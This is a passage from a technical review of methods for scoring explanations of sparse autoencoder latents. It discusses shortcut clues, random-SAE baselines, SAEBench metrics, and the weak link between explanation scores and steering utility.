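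The position of the marks is another clue to whether a snippet is activating. In 91% of the activating snippets for GPT-2 Small, the latent peaks on the ninth of 17 tokens, and answering "yes" whenever that token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, instead always marks the same position in non-activating snippets, so a rule that checks this position reaches 0.978. Detection tests don't mark tokens, so these clues don't affect them.

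However, the scorers might not use these clues. When Chen marked the non-activating snippets in the same pattern as the activating ones, the counting and position rules did no better than chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used position, since it accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Chen also used Llama to rescore the two Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 and 16,000 latents. Removing the clues changed the gap between their scores by 0.004, much less than the published difference of 0.03.

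Chen concludes that the level of a score gives little information about the explanation on these data, but doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong. A separate test for changes in the ranking of latents found no clear harm, though the test was weak. When Chen planted a position clue in half of the latents, the test did not detect it in any of 200 trials.

### Credit for finding the right passage

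Simulation scores can also be high for a reason unrelated to which tokens activate the latent. Chen splits the correlation $r$ between true and predicted activations into a part between passages and a part within them:

$$r = \eta\,\hat{\eta}\,r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}$$

The correlation within passages is $r_w$, and the correlation between the passages' means is $r_b$. The share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages is $\eta^2$, and the same share for the predictions is $\hat{\eta}^2$. If a simulator predicts the same value for every token in a passage, its predictions vary only between passages, so its score can't exceed $\eta$.

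For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from Bills and colleagues' study, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored only 0.160. Reaching 0.288 would require knowing each passage's true mean activation, so it is an upper limit on what passage-level predictions can score. Still, it shows that an explanation could get a respectable score just by identifying the topic of the top passages. For example, "string instruments" can do this even if the latent fires only on words about tuning. Reporting $r_w$ separately would show how much of the score comes from predicting the right tokens.

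### A stricter rule for reporting scores

Chen proposes to treat a score as evidence about an explanation only if

$$\text{score}(f;e) > S_{\mathcal{G}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(f;\tilde{e}) \le S_{\mathcal{G}},$$

where $f$ is the scorer, $e$ the explanation, $\tilde{e}$ an explanation that belongs to another latent, and $S_{\mathcal{G}}$ the best score that any rule in a chosen set achieves on the same snippets without an explanation.

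A test can meet this standard. Chen cut passages from web text so that a latent's peak could fall anywhere in the passage, and had a commercial decision model called Jev simulate 49 latents. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 when it was given the right explanations and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. Always predicting a peak in the middle of the passage scored 0.003.

The rule does not detect explanations that are too broad. For the "don't stop" latent, "the word *stop*" would easily score higher than both the counting rule and an explanation of some other latent. Another control could replace each explanation with a deliberately broader one, much as Oikarinen and colleagues did with their extra labels. If "the word *stop*" scored as high as "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*", the test would not measure how precise an explanation is.

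### SAEs with nothing learned to find

One can also keep the test the same and remove what the SAE is supposed to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, explanation scores and reconstruction metrics were similar to those for trained models. Korznikov and colleagues made the SAE's directions random instead (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). According to Chanin, these baselines matched trained SAEs on explanation scores, sparse probing and causal editing.

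One reply to the first result is that the explanations may be correct. A model with random weights still turns each token into its own vector, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on every "stop". "The word *stop*" is then a perfect explanation of this latent, although the model has learned nothing. On this view, the test does measure whether people can predict when a latent fires, but a high score isn't evidence that the latent matters to the model's computation. Heap and colleagues similarly regard the usual scores as useful but insufficient, and recommend adding random baselines and measures of how abstract the latents are.

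Some random SAEs do score lower than trained ones. Chanin gave an SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold so that about as many latents fired per token as in a trained Gemma Scope SAE. The random SAE scored 0.694 on the explanation test and the trained one 0.790, a gap far larger than the noise. This suggests that the result depends on which parts of the SAE are random. It doesn't refute Korznikov and colleagues, because their baselines may have kept more of the trained SAE's structure.

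Near-miss negatives probably wouldn't separate trained from untrained models. If the untrained model's latent fires on every "stop", no near miss can contradict its explanation. A latent in a trained model that depends on context would be harder to explain precisely, so the trained model might even score lower. Within a trained model, though, near misses should lower the scores of latents with random directions more than those of latents that follow a clear rule. A latent with a random direction may fire on texts that happen to lie close together, as in the BERT illusion, but not on very similar texts just below its threshold, and a short explanation would rarely describe that boundary.

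The explanation test doesn't measure a latent's effect on the reconstruction at all. In another of Chanin's controls, shuffling the decoder directions among the latents gave each latent the wrong effect but didn't change when it fired, and the explanation score stayed at 0.790.

### Scores that get worse with training

A good measure should at least improve as an SAE is trained. Chanin followed four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B over 1.5 billion tokens of training, and their explanation and sparse probing scores improved. Two other SAEBench measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did not always improve. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether setting a few latents to zero damages a classifier for one class more than classifiers for the others. Both scores fell during training when the tests zeroed 500 latents.

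A more basic problem with spurious correlation removal is that it can give more accurate SAEs lower scores, as tests on artificial data with known features show. Chanin included an ideal SAE with exactly the right directions and activations, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when ten latents were zeroed. When 500 were zeroed, SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Sparse probing was much better at giving these SAEs higher scores, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 when the dictionary was large enough to contain at least some of the features tested.

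This check doesn't work for explanation scores, because artificial features have no text to describe. The closest substitute is a unit whose correct explanation is known, such as the output neurons that Oikarinen and colleagues used. But these units usually fire far more often than the latents of a large dictionary.

### Whether a high score predicts usefulness

Researchers also want latents that are useful for tasks such as steering a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five types of SAE and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they compared the SAEBench explanation score with a steering score. To calculate the steering score, they amplified a latent while the model responded to an instruction, and a language model rated the response on whether it expressed the latent's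 concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

Kendall's $\tau_b$ between the SAEs' explanation scores and their steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. A value of 1 means that both scores rank the SAEs identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. If there are no ties, 0.298 means that the SAE with the higher explanation score is also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. Agreement was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and slightly negative at the two highest L0 levels.

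Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering performance improved by 53% over the best existing selection method, but its agreement with explanation scores fell to about zero.

The weak agreement isn't surprising, since the explanation test depends on the encoder and steering depends on the decoder. An SAE with shuffled decoder directions would keep its explanation score but steer towards the wrong concepts. Explanation scores may be a better guide to tasks that depend on when latents fire, such as monitoring a model for harmful requests. For those tasks, though, the number of false alarms in natural text matters more than accuracy in a balanced test. All 90 SAEs had about 16,000 latents, so the study doesn't show whether the agreement changes with width.

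### What a comparison of widths should report

A fair comparison gives both dictionaries the same corpus, explainer, scorer and prompts, and repeats the test on several samples of text. The difference should be calculated separately for each sample, because errors that affect both dictionaries equally then cancel out. In this invented example, the scores vary a lot but the difference hardly does:

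| Sample | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

The larger dictionary does better every time. But if one paper had reported the smaller dictionary's score on sample 3 and another had reported the larger dictionary's score on sample 2, a reader would have concluded that the smaller dictionary was better by 0.11.

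Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, how they chose the snippets, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability. Repeating the test need not be expensive. Chanin spent about $30 on language models to run the explanation test five times on each of four SAEs.

Baseline scores can also change with width, so each width needs its own baselines. Klotz and colleagues found that wider untrained SAEs on image models matched concepts better. In Chen's study, the counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents than on the one with 16,000. A comparison should include the best rule that ignores the explanation, a shuffled explanation, and a random SAE with the same width and L0. It should also report how many latents were left out at each width and how the rest were weighted.

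Finally, the comparison should include separate results for random negatives and near misses, and an estimate of precision in natural text. If the wider dictionary does better with random negatives but worse with near misses, its explanations may not have narrowed as much as its latents, or its latents may have more gaps. Measuring sensitivity on texts written from the examples alone would help tell which.
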